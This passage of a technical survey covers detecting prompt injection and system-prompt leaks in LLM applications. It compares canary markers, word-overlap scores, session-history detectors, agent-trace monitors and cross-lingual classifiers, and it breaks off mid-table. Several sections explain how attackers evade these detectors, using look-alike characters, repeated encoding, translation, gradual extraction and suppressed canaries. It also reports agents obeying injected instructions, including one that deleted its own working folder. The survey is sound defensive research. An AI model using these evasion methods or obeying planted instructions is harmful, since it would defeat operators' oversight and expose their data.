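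Small classifiers are also cheaper. Heimann and colleagues note that all eleven of theirs can run on a MacBook Pro, with no fee per call. To reduce the cost of judging, they used the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 to screen every text and sent only the flagged ones to Claude Opus 4.8. This cost 6.5 times less than using Opus for everything. It also reduced the share of harmless instructions to an AI system that were wrongly flagged, from 80% with Haiku alone to zero. But this setup can't catch attacks that Haiku misses, because they are never sent to Opus.

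A classifier can also screen texts first and send only those it is unsure about to a language model. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model to predict which of several lightweight detectors would be right about a given text, and called GPT-4o when those detectors disagreed. Compared with using GPT-4o for every text, this cut the share of missed attacks from 11.8% to 6.3% and total running time by 40%, but raised the false alarm rate from 2.1% to 7.2%.

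Using a classifier's own uncertainty to decide which texts go to the judge worked much worse for Lan and colleagues. With the larger Prompt Guard 2 as the classifier, they had to send 91.9% of texts to the judge to miss no more than 1% of attacks. The system then also flagged 40.6% of harmless texts, because they had set the judge to miss as few attacks as possible. The classifier gave the attacks it missed an average score of about 0.01, so it was confident about the very texts that needed the judge's review. A team considering this arrangement can check for the problem by looking at the scores its classifier gives to known missed attacks.

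## Detecting a leaked system prompt in the output

Detecting a leaked system prompt is a narrower task than detecting an attack in unfamiliar text, because the operator already has the text that shouldn't appear and can compare each answer with it. A match is also evidence that an attack succeeded, whereas most of the detectors described so far show only that someone tried.

The comparison needs the system prompt and the model's output, and a default trace contains neither. A team can record the outputs and keep the prompt in a separate, restricted file, as long as the monitor compares each output with the prompt version that was live when the model produced it. The monitor should check tool-call arguments as well as answers, because an agent could put its instructions in an email without showing them to the user.

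Searching the output for a canary string, or counting the word sequences it shares with the system prompt, mainly catches exact and near copies. Comparing the meanings of the two texts can also catch a paraphrase.

### A marker that should never appear

A canary is a random marker that the application places in the system prompt. The monitor searches each output for the marker and raises an alert if the marker appears. Vigil and Rebuff, two of the packages whose rules and similarity searches Gakh and Bahsi tested, both include this check. Vigil generates a new marker for each conversation, with 16 hexadecimal characters between fixed symbols. There are about 18 billion billion such strings, so an output will almost never contain the right one by chance. The monitor must search only the outputs, because the recorded input to every model call contains the marker.

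Changing the marker for each conversation also helps operators trace a leak. If a copy of the prompt appears on a public website with its marker intact, an operator who recorded each conversation's marker can find the conversation it came from.

The check works only if the model copies the marker along with the instructions, and in Gakh and Bahsi's test it rarely did. They ran several versions of the check on their 11,000 requests, all of which had made GPT-3.5 reveal its system prompt:

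| Version of the check | Leaks caught, depending on the type of request |
|---|---|
| Vigil, marker before the system prompt | 0% |
| Vigil, marker between two sentences of the prompt | 0% |
| Rebuff, marker before the system prompt | 0–1% |
| Rebuff, with an instruction about the marker | 41–94% |

The answers repeated the instructions without the marker, probably because the model didn't treat the marker as part of them. Manual tests suggested that the model interpreted Vigil's fixed symbols as code comment syntax, which may be why moving the marker didn't help.

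The version that worked adds a sentence to the end of the system prompt telling the model that the marker is a secret, to be included only if someone asks for the instructions. This caught 72% of leaks overall, but only 41% of those from plain requests. The best result, 94%, was for requests that combined an override phrase with another technique.

Gakh and Bahsi give no false-alarm rate for this version, but their other figures suggest that the canary check raised between 6 and 16 false alarms on 1,000 harmless prompts. Rebuff as a whole flagged 34 of those prompts, and its other checks can account for at most 28 of them. A different combination of detectors that included the same canary check flagged 16 in all. The false alarms presumably occurred because the model sometimes included its secret in a response when nobody had asked for its instructions.

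These results are from June 2025, when GPT-3.5 was already old. The same requests leaked the prompt only about 2% of the time on GPT-4o and 19% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and newer models have since replaced both. The test doesn't show whether a current model that leaks its instructions would include the canary. A team that relies on one can check this by making its own application recite its prompt in a test environment.

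Alpay and Alpay (2026) point out in *AgentSecBench* that a canary in an answer proves a disclosure, but its absence doesn't rule one out, because a paraphrase can reveal the content without the canary.

### Counting shared word sequences

The monitor can also search the answer for parts of the system prompt, which works even if the model leaves out the canary. Gakh and Bahsi expect this to take more computation than a canary check, since the system prompt and the answer can each be 3,000 characters or longer. The extra computation is still small compared with generating the answer.

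A common method divides the prompt into overlapping sequences of n words, called n-grams, and looks for each one in the answer:

overlap = prompt sequences found in the answer / all sequences in the prompt

Suppose the cooking site's system prompt reads: "Only discuss food. Never recommend raw chicken. Mention our sponsor's pans first." It has 12 words and therefore 10 three-word sequences, from "only discuss food" to "sponsor's pans first". Ignoring capitals and punctuation, some possible answers would score as follows:

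| Answer | Sequences found | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| An exact copy of the prompt | 10 | 100% |
| A copy with "suggest" in place of "mention" | 7 | 70% |
| Only the last sentence of the prompt | 3 | 30% |
| "I never recommend raw chicken" | 2 | 20% |
| "I stick to cooking, warn against undercooked poultry and promote a partner's cookware" | 0 | 0% |

Changing one word removes the three sequences that contain it. Shorter sequences would make the measure more tolerant of such changes, but they would also match more ordinary phrases. With single words, almost any answer about chicken would score above zero.

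Another measure, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even with other words in between. The copy with one changed word keeps 11 of the 12 words in order, or 92%. But the usual ROUGE-L score also counts how much of the answer matches, which makes it a poor basis for an alert. If a 120-word answer contains the whole 12-word prompt, the match covers 100% of the prompt but only 10% of the answer, and the combined score is about 0.18. A monitor should therefore measure only the share of the prompt that appears in the answer.

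### Paraphrased rules

The paraphrase in the table reveals every rule but scores zero. To catch it, the monitor can compare the prompt with the answer by cosine similarity, as Vigil and Rebuff compare requests with stored attacks. Comparing individual sentences makes sense, because one leaked rule would have little effect on the vector of a long answer about soup.

A suitable similarity threshold is hard to find. In *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain why for applications that answer questions from private documents. A proper answer draws on the same passages as a leak and can mean much the same thing, so similarity alone doesn't separate permitted use from disclosure. The problem is smaller for system prompts, since most of the cooking assistant's answers about soup don't restate its rules. But if it declines to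 write a football limerick because it only covers food, its refusal means nearly the same as the first line of its prompt.

Nayan and colleagues mention PromptKeeper, which tests how likely the model was to produce a given answer and regenerates suspicious answers with a dummy prompt. PromptKeeper needs the model's probabilities and control over its output, so a team that only receives traces can't use it.

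### A second run to catch a missing canary

An attacker who knows about a canary can try to make the model leave it out, so CanaryRAG (Xie et al., April 2026) also treats a missing canary as evidence. It protects the private documents in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where an application searches a document collection and adds relevant passages to the model's input. It doesn't protect the system prompt, but the problem is similar.

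CanaryRAG inserts random marker strings at the start of sentences in the retrieved passages, then runs two models in parallel. One answers the user's question, and its answer should never contain a marker. Since a marker could be split across two chunks of output, CanaryRAG holds back each chunk until it has checked it together with the next one, so it can stop an answer before the user sees the marker.

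The second run repeats the question and adds an instruction to copy out one of the retrieved passages, including its markers. With an ordinary question, the model should comply. If more than one marker is missing from the copy, CanaryRAG raises an alert, because something in the question has probably suppressed or altered the markers. In the tests, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, did the copying.

Xie and colleagues measured how much the second run adds on a medical question-answering application built on Llama 3.1 8B:

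| Attacker | Caught with the first run alone | Caught with both runs |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no attempt to avoid the markers | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Tries to suppress the markers | 51.8% | 94.1% |
| Tries to disguise the output | 23.4% | 95.6% |

The second run made little difference against the first attacker but was essential against the other two. In three applications, all built on small open models, CanaryRAG flagged only 0.08% to 0.15% of harmless questions and barely changed answer quality.

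Two automated attacks also made up to 1,500 attempts each on every application. They recovered between 49.6% and 97.4% of the passages without a defence, and between 0.2% and 8.8% with CanaryRAG, even though CanaryRAG never barred the attacker from trying again. A passage counted as recovered only if the output had a ROUGE-L score above 0.5 and a cosine similarity above 0.85 with the original, so these figures exclude less exact disclosures.

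The defense uses 1.90 times the computation of an undefended application. Answers took about as long as before because the runs happen at the same time, but the operator needs enough capacity for both. The copying model can stay small when the main model is large, so the defense should add proportionally less computation to an application built on a larger model.

Xie and colleagues suggest blocking a user only after several alerts, which makes wrongful blocks rarer. At a false-alarm rate of 0.15%, a harmless user who asks 100 questions has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of triggering three or more alerts. This assumes that false alarms are independent, which is doubtful for someone who keeps asking the same kind of question.

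It isn't clear how well the method would work for system prompts. The markers in CanaryRAG usually came along with the copied text, while those in Gakh and Bahsi's test didn't. Placement alone can't explain the difference, because moving Vigil's marker inside the prompt had no effect. The two tests also used different models, markers and attacks. The second run could also cause false alarms, because a model trained not to recite system prompts might refuse to make the copy.

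Paraphrase also matters more for system prompts than for document collections. Xie and colleagues argue that summaries are little use to an attacker trying to reconstruct a document collection, because they lose details and the attacker can't tell which parts the model invented. That is reasonable for a medical archive, but a competitor who wants to imitate the cooking assistant would learn enough from a paraphrase of its three rules.

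### Leaks that leave nothing to match

If the model translates its instructions, the answer may share no word sequences with the prompt. If it encodes or rearranges them, comparing meanings can also fail, and a canary may become unrecognisable. A monitor can undo common encodings and translate answers into the language of the prompt before comparing them. Gakh and Bahsi doubt that any detector could keep up with every transformation a capable model can perform.

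**Partial leaks.** An answer that contains only the last sentence of the cooking prompt scores 30%, so a 50% threshold would miss it. That sentence mentions the sponsorship, which may be the only thing in the prompt that the operator wants to hide. Scoring each sentence of the prompt separately would catch this leak, though a short sentence is more likely to appear in a harmless answer.

An attacker might extract the system prompt gradually, getting one sentence in each of three answers. Those answers would score 10%, 20% and 30% separately, but together they contain six of the ten sequences, or 60%. A monitor can add up the parts that have appeared so far if the trace links the answers to the same conversation. It would still miss an attacker who starts a new conversation each time, unless it can link those conversations to one user.

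**Rules revealed by behaviour.** OWASP considers it almost certain that attackers can work out many of a system prompt's restrictions by using the application and watching how it responds. A visitor who asks for ten recipes and sees the same brand of pan in each can guess that the site has a sponsor. The answers do what the operator asked for without quoting or paraphrasing the prompt, so comparing them with the prompt can't detect the leak.

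### When the assistant may explain its rules

Some answers should resemble the system prompt. If a visitor asks the cooking assistant about chicken tartare, it should say that it never recommends raw chicken. That answer scores 20%, close to the 30% for a leak of the sponsorship rule. A bank's customer who asks about the daily transaction limit should usually get the figure, even if the chatbot takes it from its system prompt.

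The system prompt in Gakh and Bahsi's own test shows how common false alarms could be. Apart from telling the assistant to be helpful, it was mostly a list of abilities, such as listing the available documents, reading them and answering questions about them. If a user asked what the assistant could do, an honest reply would repeat much of that list, and flagging that reply as a leak would be a false positive.

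Operators can avoid many of these false alarms by deciding in advance which sentences the assistant may reveal and leaving them out of the comparison. If the cooking site treats its first two rules as public, only the three sequences in the last sentence count. The answer about raw chicken then scores zero, and a word-for-word leak of the sponsorship rule scores 100%.

An assistant can explain a rule without repeating a canary's random string, so an alert from a canary that the prompt doesn't mention deserves a quick response. For an overlap alert, someone may need to read the answer before deciding whether it matters.

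### What belongs in a system prompt

How much a leak alert matters depends on what the prompt contains. OWASP advises operators not to treat the prompt as a secret and, in its 2025 entry, to keep passwords, access keys, database names and permission structures in systems that the model can't directly access.

Alpay and Alpay state the same point formally. If a defence removes every copy of a secret from the model's input, the model can output the secret only by chance, and for a long random password that chance is negligible. An instruction to keep the password confidential offers no such guarantee, because the password is still in the input.

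OWASP adds that the software that enforces permissions in the model's place should be predictable and auditable. In the bank's case, the payment system should reject any transfer above $5,000, regardless of what the customer has learned or what the chatbot has agreed to. OWASP recommends using separate agents for tasks that require different levels of access, and giving each agent only the access it needs.

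According to HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, the 2026 edition's new entry on hidden context exposure extends this advice to retrieved policy documents, tool descriptions and workflow rules. Operators should assume that attackers can discover all of this text, and design their applications so that disclosure does little damage. A monitor that compares answers only with the system prompt would miss a leaked tool description. Some of the requests in Gakh and Bahsi's test could reveal the tool descriptions along with the system prompt.

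Gakh and Bahsi agree that the system prompt is a poor place for secrets but give two reasons to detect leaks anyway. First, people buy and sell some prompts, so copying one can cause a loss even if it contains no password. Second, an attacker has more to gain from knowing an agent's instructions when the agent can take sensitive actions, such as making purchases. One of OWASP's examples supports the second reason. An attacker extracts a system prompt that forbids offensive content, external links and running code, then writes an injection to get around those rules.

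The two positions are compatible, and OWASP itself recommends an independent system that inspects the model's output. A sensible operator would first remove anything dangerous from the prompt and then decide whether the rest is worth monitoring. It may not be for the cooking site, but a company that sells its prompts could use an early alert to help identify the account that copied one. The operator can't take back a prompt that someone has already published, though, and further alerts about the same text are of little use until the operator rewrites it.

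## Signals across turns and in an agent's actions

An attacker who extracts a system prompt one sentence at a time may never send a message that looks suspicious on its own. The evidence is in the sequence, which a filter on single messages can't check. A trace store keeps that sequence, including the user's earlier questions, the order of the assistant's steps, what each tool returned, and what the assistant did next.

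### Many versions of one question

AdvGuard, the October 2026 system from Nayan and colleagues, uses a session's history to find attempts to extract the system prompt. It needs only the user's queries, in order, and a session identifier. Suppose a visitor asks the cooking assistant what guidelines it follows, then how they begin, and then what their precise wording is. Any of these could come from a curious customer, but together they look like an attempt to copy the prompt. AdvGuard processes each query in up to four steps:

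1. A DeBERTa classifier trained on extraction attempts gives the query a score from 0 to 1. AdvGuard can block a query immediately if it scores above 0.8.
2. If the query passes, AdvGuard finds the most similar earlier query in the session and links the two if their cosine similarity exceeds a threshold. Nayan and colleagues set this threshold using 10,000 harmless queries, so that unrelated questions usually stay unlinked.
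3. AdvGuard adds up the similarities within each group of linked queries, so four links of 0.8 give a total of 3.2. It then applies Grubbs' test, a standard test for outliers, which divides the gap between the largest total and the average by the standard deviation of the totals.
4. If a group is an outlier, a small neural network examines how its links are arranged. Four links can form a chain, in which each question resembles the previous one, or a star, in which four questions all resemble a fifth. Both have a total of 3.2, so only this step can distinguish them.

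If the network classifies the group as an attack, AdvGuard refuses further queries from that session.

Nayan and colleagues mixed queries from four published attacks into five collections of harmless queries. AdvGuard caught between 91.1% and 100% of the attack queries, with false-alarm rates of up to 3.4%. The average delay was about 33 milliseconds, and one query in a hundred took longer than about 99 milliseconds. AdvGuard's advantage over single-message filters was largest for LeakAgent, an attack that uses a trained model to write its questions. AdvGuard caught at least 94% of LeakAgent's queries, compared with about 71% for LLM Guard and about 35% for Prompt Guard 2.

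When Nayan and colleagues hid attacks in ordinary multi-turn conversations, the query score alone caught 69% of the attack queries. Adding the similarity graph and the statistical filter raised this to 100%. The neural network reduced false alarms from 6.7% to 3.2% on WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. But in a separate test on other attack collections, the query score alone caught at least 95%, so the benefit of keeping a history depends heavily on the attack.

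The paper's F1 scores are less trustworthy than these rates. Nayan and colleagues say that one query in ten was an attack. At that ratio, catching 99.95% of attacks with a 3.4% false-alarm rate would give an F1 of about 87%, but they report 98.1%.

The tests also included two attacks that revise their questions after each answer or refusal. Without a defence, these attacks recovered the exact system prompt in 73% to 95% of cases, depending on the attack and the model. With AdvGuard, they recovered it in at most 1%. The target models were GPT-2, Falcon3, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, all open models from 2024 or earlier.

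The third and fourth steps start only when a group contains at least 30 queries. The test streams contained thousands of queries, but only the query score would apply to an attacker who needs three questions to extract the cooking assistant's three rules. Nayan and colleagues also exclude several accounts acting together, sessions the operator can't link, and attacks that arrive only through documents or tools. The last exclusion applies to the email assistant, because the stranger never sends it a query.

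### A call that the request does not explain

The stranger's email may read like any other business message, but the assistant's response to it contains two signals. First, the user asked the assistant to deal with anything urgent, and it sent a supplier contract to an address the user had never mentioned, which the request doesn't clearly call for. Second, it sent private data out of the company just after reading text from outside. A monitor can look for either signal without recognising the wording of the attack.

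It is hard to decide what a vague request allows. *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) combines the request with stored knowledge about the steps such tasks usually involve, then checks whether each tool call has a permitted action and target and meets any conditions on the task. A reply to an urgent email might pass, while sending a contract to an unknown address might fail because of the target. AgentTracer uses the agent's recorded reasoning to work out what prompted each call, and traces unexplained calls to their source. If that source is outside material, such as an email from a stranger, the system attributes the calls to an injection.

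In October 2026, Yao and colleagues tested AgentTracer on 600 logs of successful attacks mixed with 9,000 harmless tool calls from five months of use of the coding agent Codex. It detected 97.3% of the attacks and found the exact point of entry in 94.2%. But every investigation started from a tool call already known to be suspicious, so the 97.3% measures how well AgentTracer explains an incident after someone has noticed it. A team scanning unmarked traffic can't expect the same rate.

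On 100 harmless runs, AgentTracer wrongly flagged 13 of 369 legitimate steps, or 3.5%. Another 25 steps had strayed from the user's request without any attack. An unexplained call may therefore be the agent's own mistake, which the operator may still want to know about. The method also depends on a record of the agent's reasoning. When Yao and colleagues linked the calls only by their order in time, detection fell from 98% to 78% on 100 attacks.

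### Fixed rules, normal behaviour and the origin of data

The simplest action monitor applies a fixed rule to the sequence of spans, such as raising an alert whenever the assistant reads outside text and then sends something outside the company. This rule would catch the stolen contract, but it would also flag every reply to a customer, because the assistant has to read the customer's email first. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem for a research agent that reads web pages and writes reports. A rule about the path from page to report can't distinguish a poisoned page from a normal one. FIDES, a system that analyzes such paths, had an F1 of only 0.522 on the paper's benchmark.

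A monitor can instead learn normal behaviour and flag departures from it. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) uses harmless traces to learn the usual order of tools and the conditions that connect them. In one example, a clinic's assistant analyses a patient's symptoms and then recommends a department. Recommending a department before any analysis breaks the usual order. Sending a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department follows that order but doesn't fit the symptom. TraceAegis had an F1 of 0.93 on healthcare traces and 0.96 on company purchasing traces, with 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal traces in each test.

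Those tests measure the detection of abnormal traces in general, not just injections, and both settings have fairly regular workflows. Mishra and Sharad point out that an agent may use different tools in a different order each time it receives the same instruction. An assistant that handles anything urgent follows few regular patterns, and its first flight booking may look as unusual as an attack.

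Another approach is to track where data came from. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, describes runtime records that connect a source, such as an incoming email, to the changes made to its content and the action it finally reaches. In ordinary software, a tracker can follow exact values through memory. This doesn't work well for a language model, which may summarise an email, translate it or just act on it. NeuroTaint, the system that Cai and colleagues built, therefore checks finished logs for three kinds of influence:

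- **Content.** The source's text appears in an action, possibly reworded. In the email example, the stranger's address appears in the arguments of `send_email`.
- **Control.** The source changes what the agent does without appearing in the action. NeuroTaint tests for this by asking whether the agent would still have made the call if neutral text had replaced the source.
- **Memory.** The agent stores something from the source and uses it in a later session. NeuroTaint keeps the record of its origin with the stored text.

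In April 2026, NeuroTaint detected 93.5% of the cases in which untrusted data influenced a sensitive action, with a precision of 92.1%. Cai and colleagues wrote the 400-scenario benchmark themselves. Such influence may be harmless, so someone still has to decide which cases matter. For example, the assistant might copy an order number from a customer's email into its reply to that customer, just as the user intended.

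A monitor can also track sensitive data instead of untrusted text. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a file containing a password, compresses it and uploads it to an approved server. Checking each step alone could allow all three. The paper's system, Argus, marks any program that reads a sensitive file, along with any file the program then writes. If a marked program attempts an action on the approved list, Argus sends the action to a language model for review. The marks last for the whole session and spread to every command the agent later runs, so one legitimate use of a password could trigger reviews of many harmless actions.

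All these links become less certain when an agent works on several assignments at once, because an ordinary trace doesn't record which assignment authorised each step. According to Mishra and Sharad, adding a session identifier doesn't fully solve this. One assignment can span several sessions if the agent retries a task or passes part of it to another agent.

### Staged attacks and measured rates

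Some of the best-known trace monitors have been demonstrated only by explaining a chosen attack. Zheng and colleagues tested AgentSight on one attack, a staged theft of a system file by a coding agent, and the judge model flagged the agent's actions as inconsistent with its stated goal. Their other two case studies concern an agent stuck in a loop and a group of agents getting in each other's way.

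*Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents four case studies of Agent-BOM, a method that uses a graph to connect an agent's tools and stored memories to its goals, reasoning and actions. An audit starts from something suspicious, traces it back to its source and forward to its effects, and checks whether the path meets the conditions for a particular type of attack.

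The case studies, published in May 2026, used the agent OpenClaw running on GPT-5. In one, an attacker disguises a deletion command as a maintenance rule, and the agent saves it in long-term memory. The agent later retrieves the rule and deletes its own working folder. Agent-BOM connects the deletion to the earlier memory entry, which would be hard to do from the later session's trace alone. But the paper reports no detection rate or false-alarm rate, and it warns that missing records can leave the graph incomplete.

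Agent-BOM detected 52 of 100 attacks in a comparison by Yao and colleagues. That figure is only a rough guide, because they were comparing Agent-BOM with their own system and had to rebuild some of the competing methods from published descriptions.

DriftNet has been tested on both attacks and harmless runs. On its September 2026 test set, it caught 98.5% of runs in which an agent obeyed an injection. Pinjari and Saint-Germain compared it with a simple statistical model that ignores the order of the steps and uses six features of a run, including the number of outside recipients and matches with 26 suspicious keywords.

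| Type of run | Flagged by the simple model | Flagged by DriftNet |
|---|---|---|
| Agent serves the attacker for the rest of the run | 90.2% | 99.8% |
| Agent obeys for one or two steps, then recovers | 11.1% | 98.6% |
| Agent obeys after a delay of several steps | 17.1% | 93.2% |
| Ordinary harmless run | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Harmless run that resembles an attack | 8.3% | 2.9% |

The large gap on brief and delayed attacks suggests that processing the steps in order helps a lot, although DriftNet also processes the full text of each step, which may explain part of the gap. All the runs are synthetic, so the gap is more informative than the absolute rates.

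In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Zavrak (2026) measured how well a monitor can detect attacks without any text. A classifier given only tool names, the links between calls, the length of each response and a coded form of the arguments had an AUROC of 0.64, not far above chance. The same kind of classifier reached 0.917 when given the text of the arguments and responses instead. A default OpenTelemetry trace omits that text, so the order of its spans is probably a weak signal.

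A simpler method, a set of decision trees that did not use the links between calls, had the best AUROC, 0.975. It caught 92.7% of attacked sessions with a false-alarm rate of 7.1%. On a second benchmark, ATBench, whose sessions typically contain only two or three tool calls, it caught 64.3% of attacked sessions and flagged 27.4% of harmless ones.

Even the better result is hard to apply to prompt injection, because the attackers in the first benchmark tampered directly with a tool's inputs or outputs. All the attacked sessions also came from one language model, while the harmless ones came from eight, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise that model's style. Zavrak also cites *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows* (2026), whose detector for OpenTelemetry traces wrongly flagged 66.7% of harmless data.

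### Late signals and missing ones

An action signal often appears only once the action is under way, and by the time a `send_email` span is finished, the contract has already been sent. Pinjari and Saint-Germain suggest running DriftNet on unfinished traces, but they expect it to identify the injection only after the first hijacked action. Detection at that point would still help against longer attacks. In one of Yao and colleagues' two sets of logs, attacks took three tool calls on average, so an alert after the first could leave time to prevent the other two. To prevent the first, a monitor has to check the proposed call inline, before it runs.

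Unusual but legitimate work can produce the same signals as an attack. If a user wants the assistant to send a contract to a new supplier who urgently needs it, the trace will show private data leaving the company for an unfamiliar recipient after an outside email. DriftNet's false alarms included ordinary visits to unfamiliar websites and routine jobs such as installing security patches. DriftNet scored 12 of its 14 false alarms above 0.99, so raising the threshold would remove few of them.

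Some attacks involve no unusual recipient. In 11 of the 12 attacks that DriftNet missed, the agent took only internal actions, such as freezing a bank card or moving an email to another folder. Nine of the 12 had no readable instruction at the step marked as the injection, so faults in the synthetic data may explain many of the misses.

An injection that changes only the model's answer leaves no unusual action to detect. For example, a recruiter's model reads a doctored CV and returns a score, just as it does for every other candidate. AgentTracer excludes attacks that don't lead to a tool call, and NeuroTaint looks for influence on tools that can do damage, such as those that send email or run code. To catch attacks that only alter an answer, a team has to rely on detectors that scan the document itself, and their results on these attacks vary widely.

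## Altered, long and unfamiliar inputs: the known bypasses

A detector that scans documents protects the assistant only if it can interpret them at least as well as the assistant can, and often it can't. It is usually a much smaller model with its own tokenizer, less training on non-English text and a shorter context window. If an attacker changes one letter in "ignore", a tokenizer may split the word into several rare fragments. A large model has usually been trained on enough misspelled text to recover the word, but a small classifier may not have been.

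Most published ways of getting past detectors exploit this mismatch. *Bypassing LLM Guardrails* (Hackett, Birch and colleagues, 2025) showed that attackers could evade six detection systems, some of them completely. Altered text that evades a detector does no harm if the assistant can't understand it either, but most tests of detectors don't check whether it can.

### Changed characters

PIDS-Bench includes 405 attacks altered by replacing letters with digits or look-alike letters, or by inserting invisible characters between them. Shire and Kim trained two neural classifiers that caught about 99% of these attacks and a simpler word-based classifier that caught about 97%. But the training data contained the same kinds of alteration, so these results show robustness only to familiar changes. Shire and Kim leave open how the classifiers would do on new ones.

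Prompt Guard 2, tested as released, caught 32% of the altered attacks. It caught only 37% of the attacks in the ordinary test, so the alterations explain few of its misses, and with 405 attacks the gap could be chance. ProtectAI v2 caught 91% of the altered attacks and 86% of the ordinary ones. This may be because the two sets contain different mixes of attacks, or because the odd characters themselves triggered the detector.

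A detector can also score well on altered text and still have thin margins. *On the Geometric Limits of Transformer Defenses against Obfuscation Attacks* (2026) describes detectors with near-perfect scores. Their internal representations of some altered prompts almost overlapped with those of unaltered prompts, while those of other altered prompts were widely scattered. The paper treats this as a fragility that accuracy doesn't reveal.

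Altered characters also cause false alarms. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) compared fifteen safety classifiers on harmful and harmless Russian requests, with and without eight kinds of alteration. When the requests were altered, twelve classifiers missed more of the harmful ones and thirteen flagged more of the harmless ones. Llama Guard 4 missed fewer harmful requests (16%, down from 38%) but flagged more harmless ones (24%, up from 7%). The comparison is rough because the unaltered set also contained other requests, and the test covered harmful content in general rather than injection.

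Their own model, HiveTraceGuard-Pro, was trained on altered examples of both harmful and harmless text, which should keep it from treating odd spelling alone as an attack. It still flagged 13% of altered harmless requests, compared with 2% of unaltered ones. The rate was highest, at 26%, for text typed with the wrong keyboard layout, which a Russian speaker can produce just by forgetting to switch from the English layout.

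### Normalising text, and its limits

Keyword monitors usually normalise text, or clean it up, before matching, but HiveTraceGuard-Pro has no such step. Adding one is the usual remedy for altered characters. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) describes a normalisation step for a related task, detecting AI-written text. The step replaces look-alike letters using a table, standardises punctuation, strips accents, removes invisible characters and collapses extra spaces.

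The table is needed because Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each character, treats a Cyrillic letter and its Latin look-alike as different letters, so standard Unicode normalisation leaves both unchanged. Even a good table has gaps, and *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026) warns that normalisation can miss look-alikes inside blocks of code. In that paper's document-search application, normalisation added less than 0.5% to the processing time.

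Normalising text too heavily can remove evidence of an attack. Akinrele and Gowda standardised characters and spacing but kept punctuation and common words because a detector may need them. Replacing every Cyrillic look-alike with a Latin letter would garble a Russian email. A team with Russian customers could replace letters only in words that mix the two alphabets, or scan the email both before and after normalisation.

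Normalising the training data can also do harm, because it removes the altered examples from which a classifier could learn. *DeBERTa-ConPara* reports this problem with its first approach, which normalised text in both training and use. The classifier now trains on raw text, and normalisation is applied only when scanning.

### Encoded text and other languages

An encoding rewrites a whole message in a different set of symbols, so normalising individual characters won't reveal the words. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) describes a scanner for payment agents that handled look-alike letters, invisible characters and six languages besides English, but missed instructions in two common encodings. The paper proposes decoding text before scanning it.

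One decoding pass may not be enough, because an attacker can encode a text more than once. The paper didn't test such cases, but it suggests decoding repeatedly until the text stops changing and scanning the result at every stage. In practice, the monitor would also need limits on the number of passes and the output size, or a single hostile message could overload it.

Translating a jailbreak can hide it from a detector that handles the language poorly. *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues* (2026) tests detectors on 30 jailbreaks and 30 harmless prompts in English and ten languages with little training data, such as Tamil, Burmese and Swahili. Across all eleven languages, Prompt Guard 2 caught 53% of the jailbreaks. GPT-5, asked whether each prompt was safe, caught 99.7%, but its 91.6% precision means it also flagged about 9% of the harmless prompts.

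A small classifier can learn the languages too. A DeBERTa model trained on a few hundred English prompts caught 47% of the jailbreaks. After its developers added translations of those prompts to the training data, it caught 97%, with about the same precision. They translated each prompt back into English and discarded translations that had lost the original meaning. A refined version caught between 83% and 100% of the jailbreaks in each language left out of its training. All of these results rest on the same 30 jailbreaks, which came from the same collection as the training prompts. They show that the classifier can detect jailbreaks in other languages, but not that it can recognise new attacks.

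A similarity search can work across languages if its embedding model gives a sentence and its translation similar vectors. *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* (Alanova, Minko and colleagues, 2026) compared prompts in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic with 13,811 stored English attacks. On a collection of familiar attack types, the search caught 92% of the English attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate, and 79% to 88% of the translations.

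On the most varied collection, the search caught only 3% to 6% of attacks. English had the lowest rate, so translation can't explain the poor results there. The search missed most attacks because few of the stored ones resembled them.

The choice of embedding model matters more in some languages than in others. On a third collection, two models caught 26% and 24% of the attacks in English, but on one set of Chinese translations the first caught 22% and the second 5%. Testing only English prompts would not have revealed this gap.

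LLM judges seem to handle encodings and translation better than small classifiers do. In October 2026, Li and colleagues tested six current judges on harmful requests the judges had flagged in plain English. When the requests were translated into Chinese, the judges missed only 8% to 14% of them.

### Unusual formats and subjects

Plain English text can still be unlike anything in a detector's training data. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) tests a classifier that works on sentence embeddings. At its default threshold of 0.25, the classifier caught all 100 encoded attacks but none of the 60 attacks that presented a harmful request in an unusual structure. Those 60 averaged a score of 0.05, and lowering the threshold to 0.03 caught all of them. A team would have to measure how many harmless prompts also score above 0.03 before using that threshold.

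Format can also cause false alarms. Shire and Kim reformatted harmless prompts about security by wrapping them as structured data like a tool's output, surrounding them with other text, or adding an official-looking prefix. Their best classifier flagged 38% of the full set of original prompts and 81% of the reformatted ones. DeBERTa-PI, a released classifier, flagged all the reformatted prompts. The originals were chosen to be difficult, so ordinary tool outputs should be flagged less often, but the increase shows how strongly a wrapper can affect the score. Removing the wrapper before scanning may help, as it did when Liu stripped the field names from AgentDojo's outputs.

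Specialist vocabulary affected the classifiers differently. DistilBERT, the smaller of the two neural models, caught at least 99% of attacks phrased in medical, legal or financial terms but only 44% of those phrased in programming terms. The word-based classifier caught 92% of the attacks phrased in programming terms but flagged 25% of harmless legal texts. A law firm and a software company could therefore reasonably choose different detectors.

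### Long documents

A long document gives an injection more harmless text to hide in, and gives a detector more chances to raise a false alarm. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *LongPIBench*, tested nine detectors on papers, CVs, email threads and code changes, most of them thousands of tokens long. The August 2026 benchmark has 100 generated documents for each of the four tasks. The table gives the range of results across the tasks for seven of the detectors:

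| Detector | Harmless documents flagged | Injected documents caught |
|---|---|---|
| A DistilBERT classifier | 100% | 100% |
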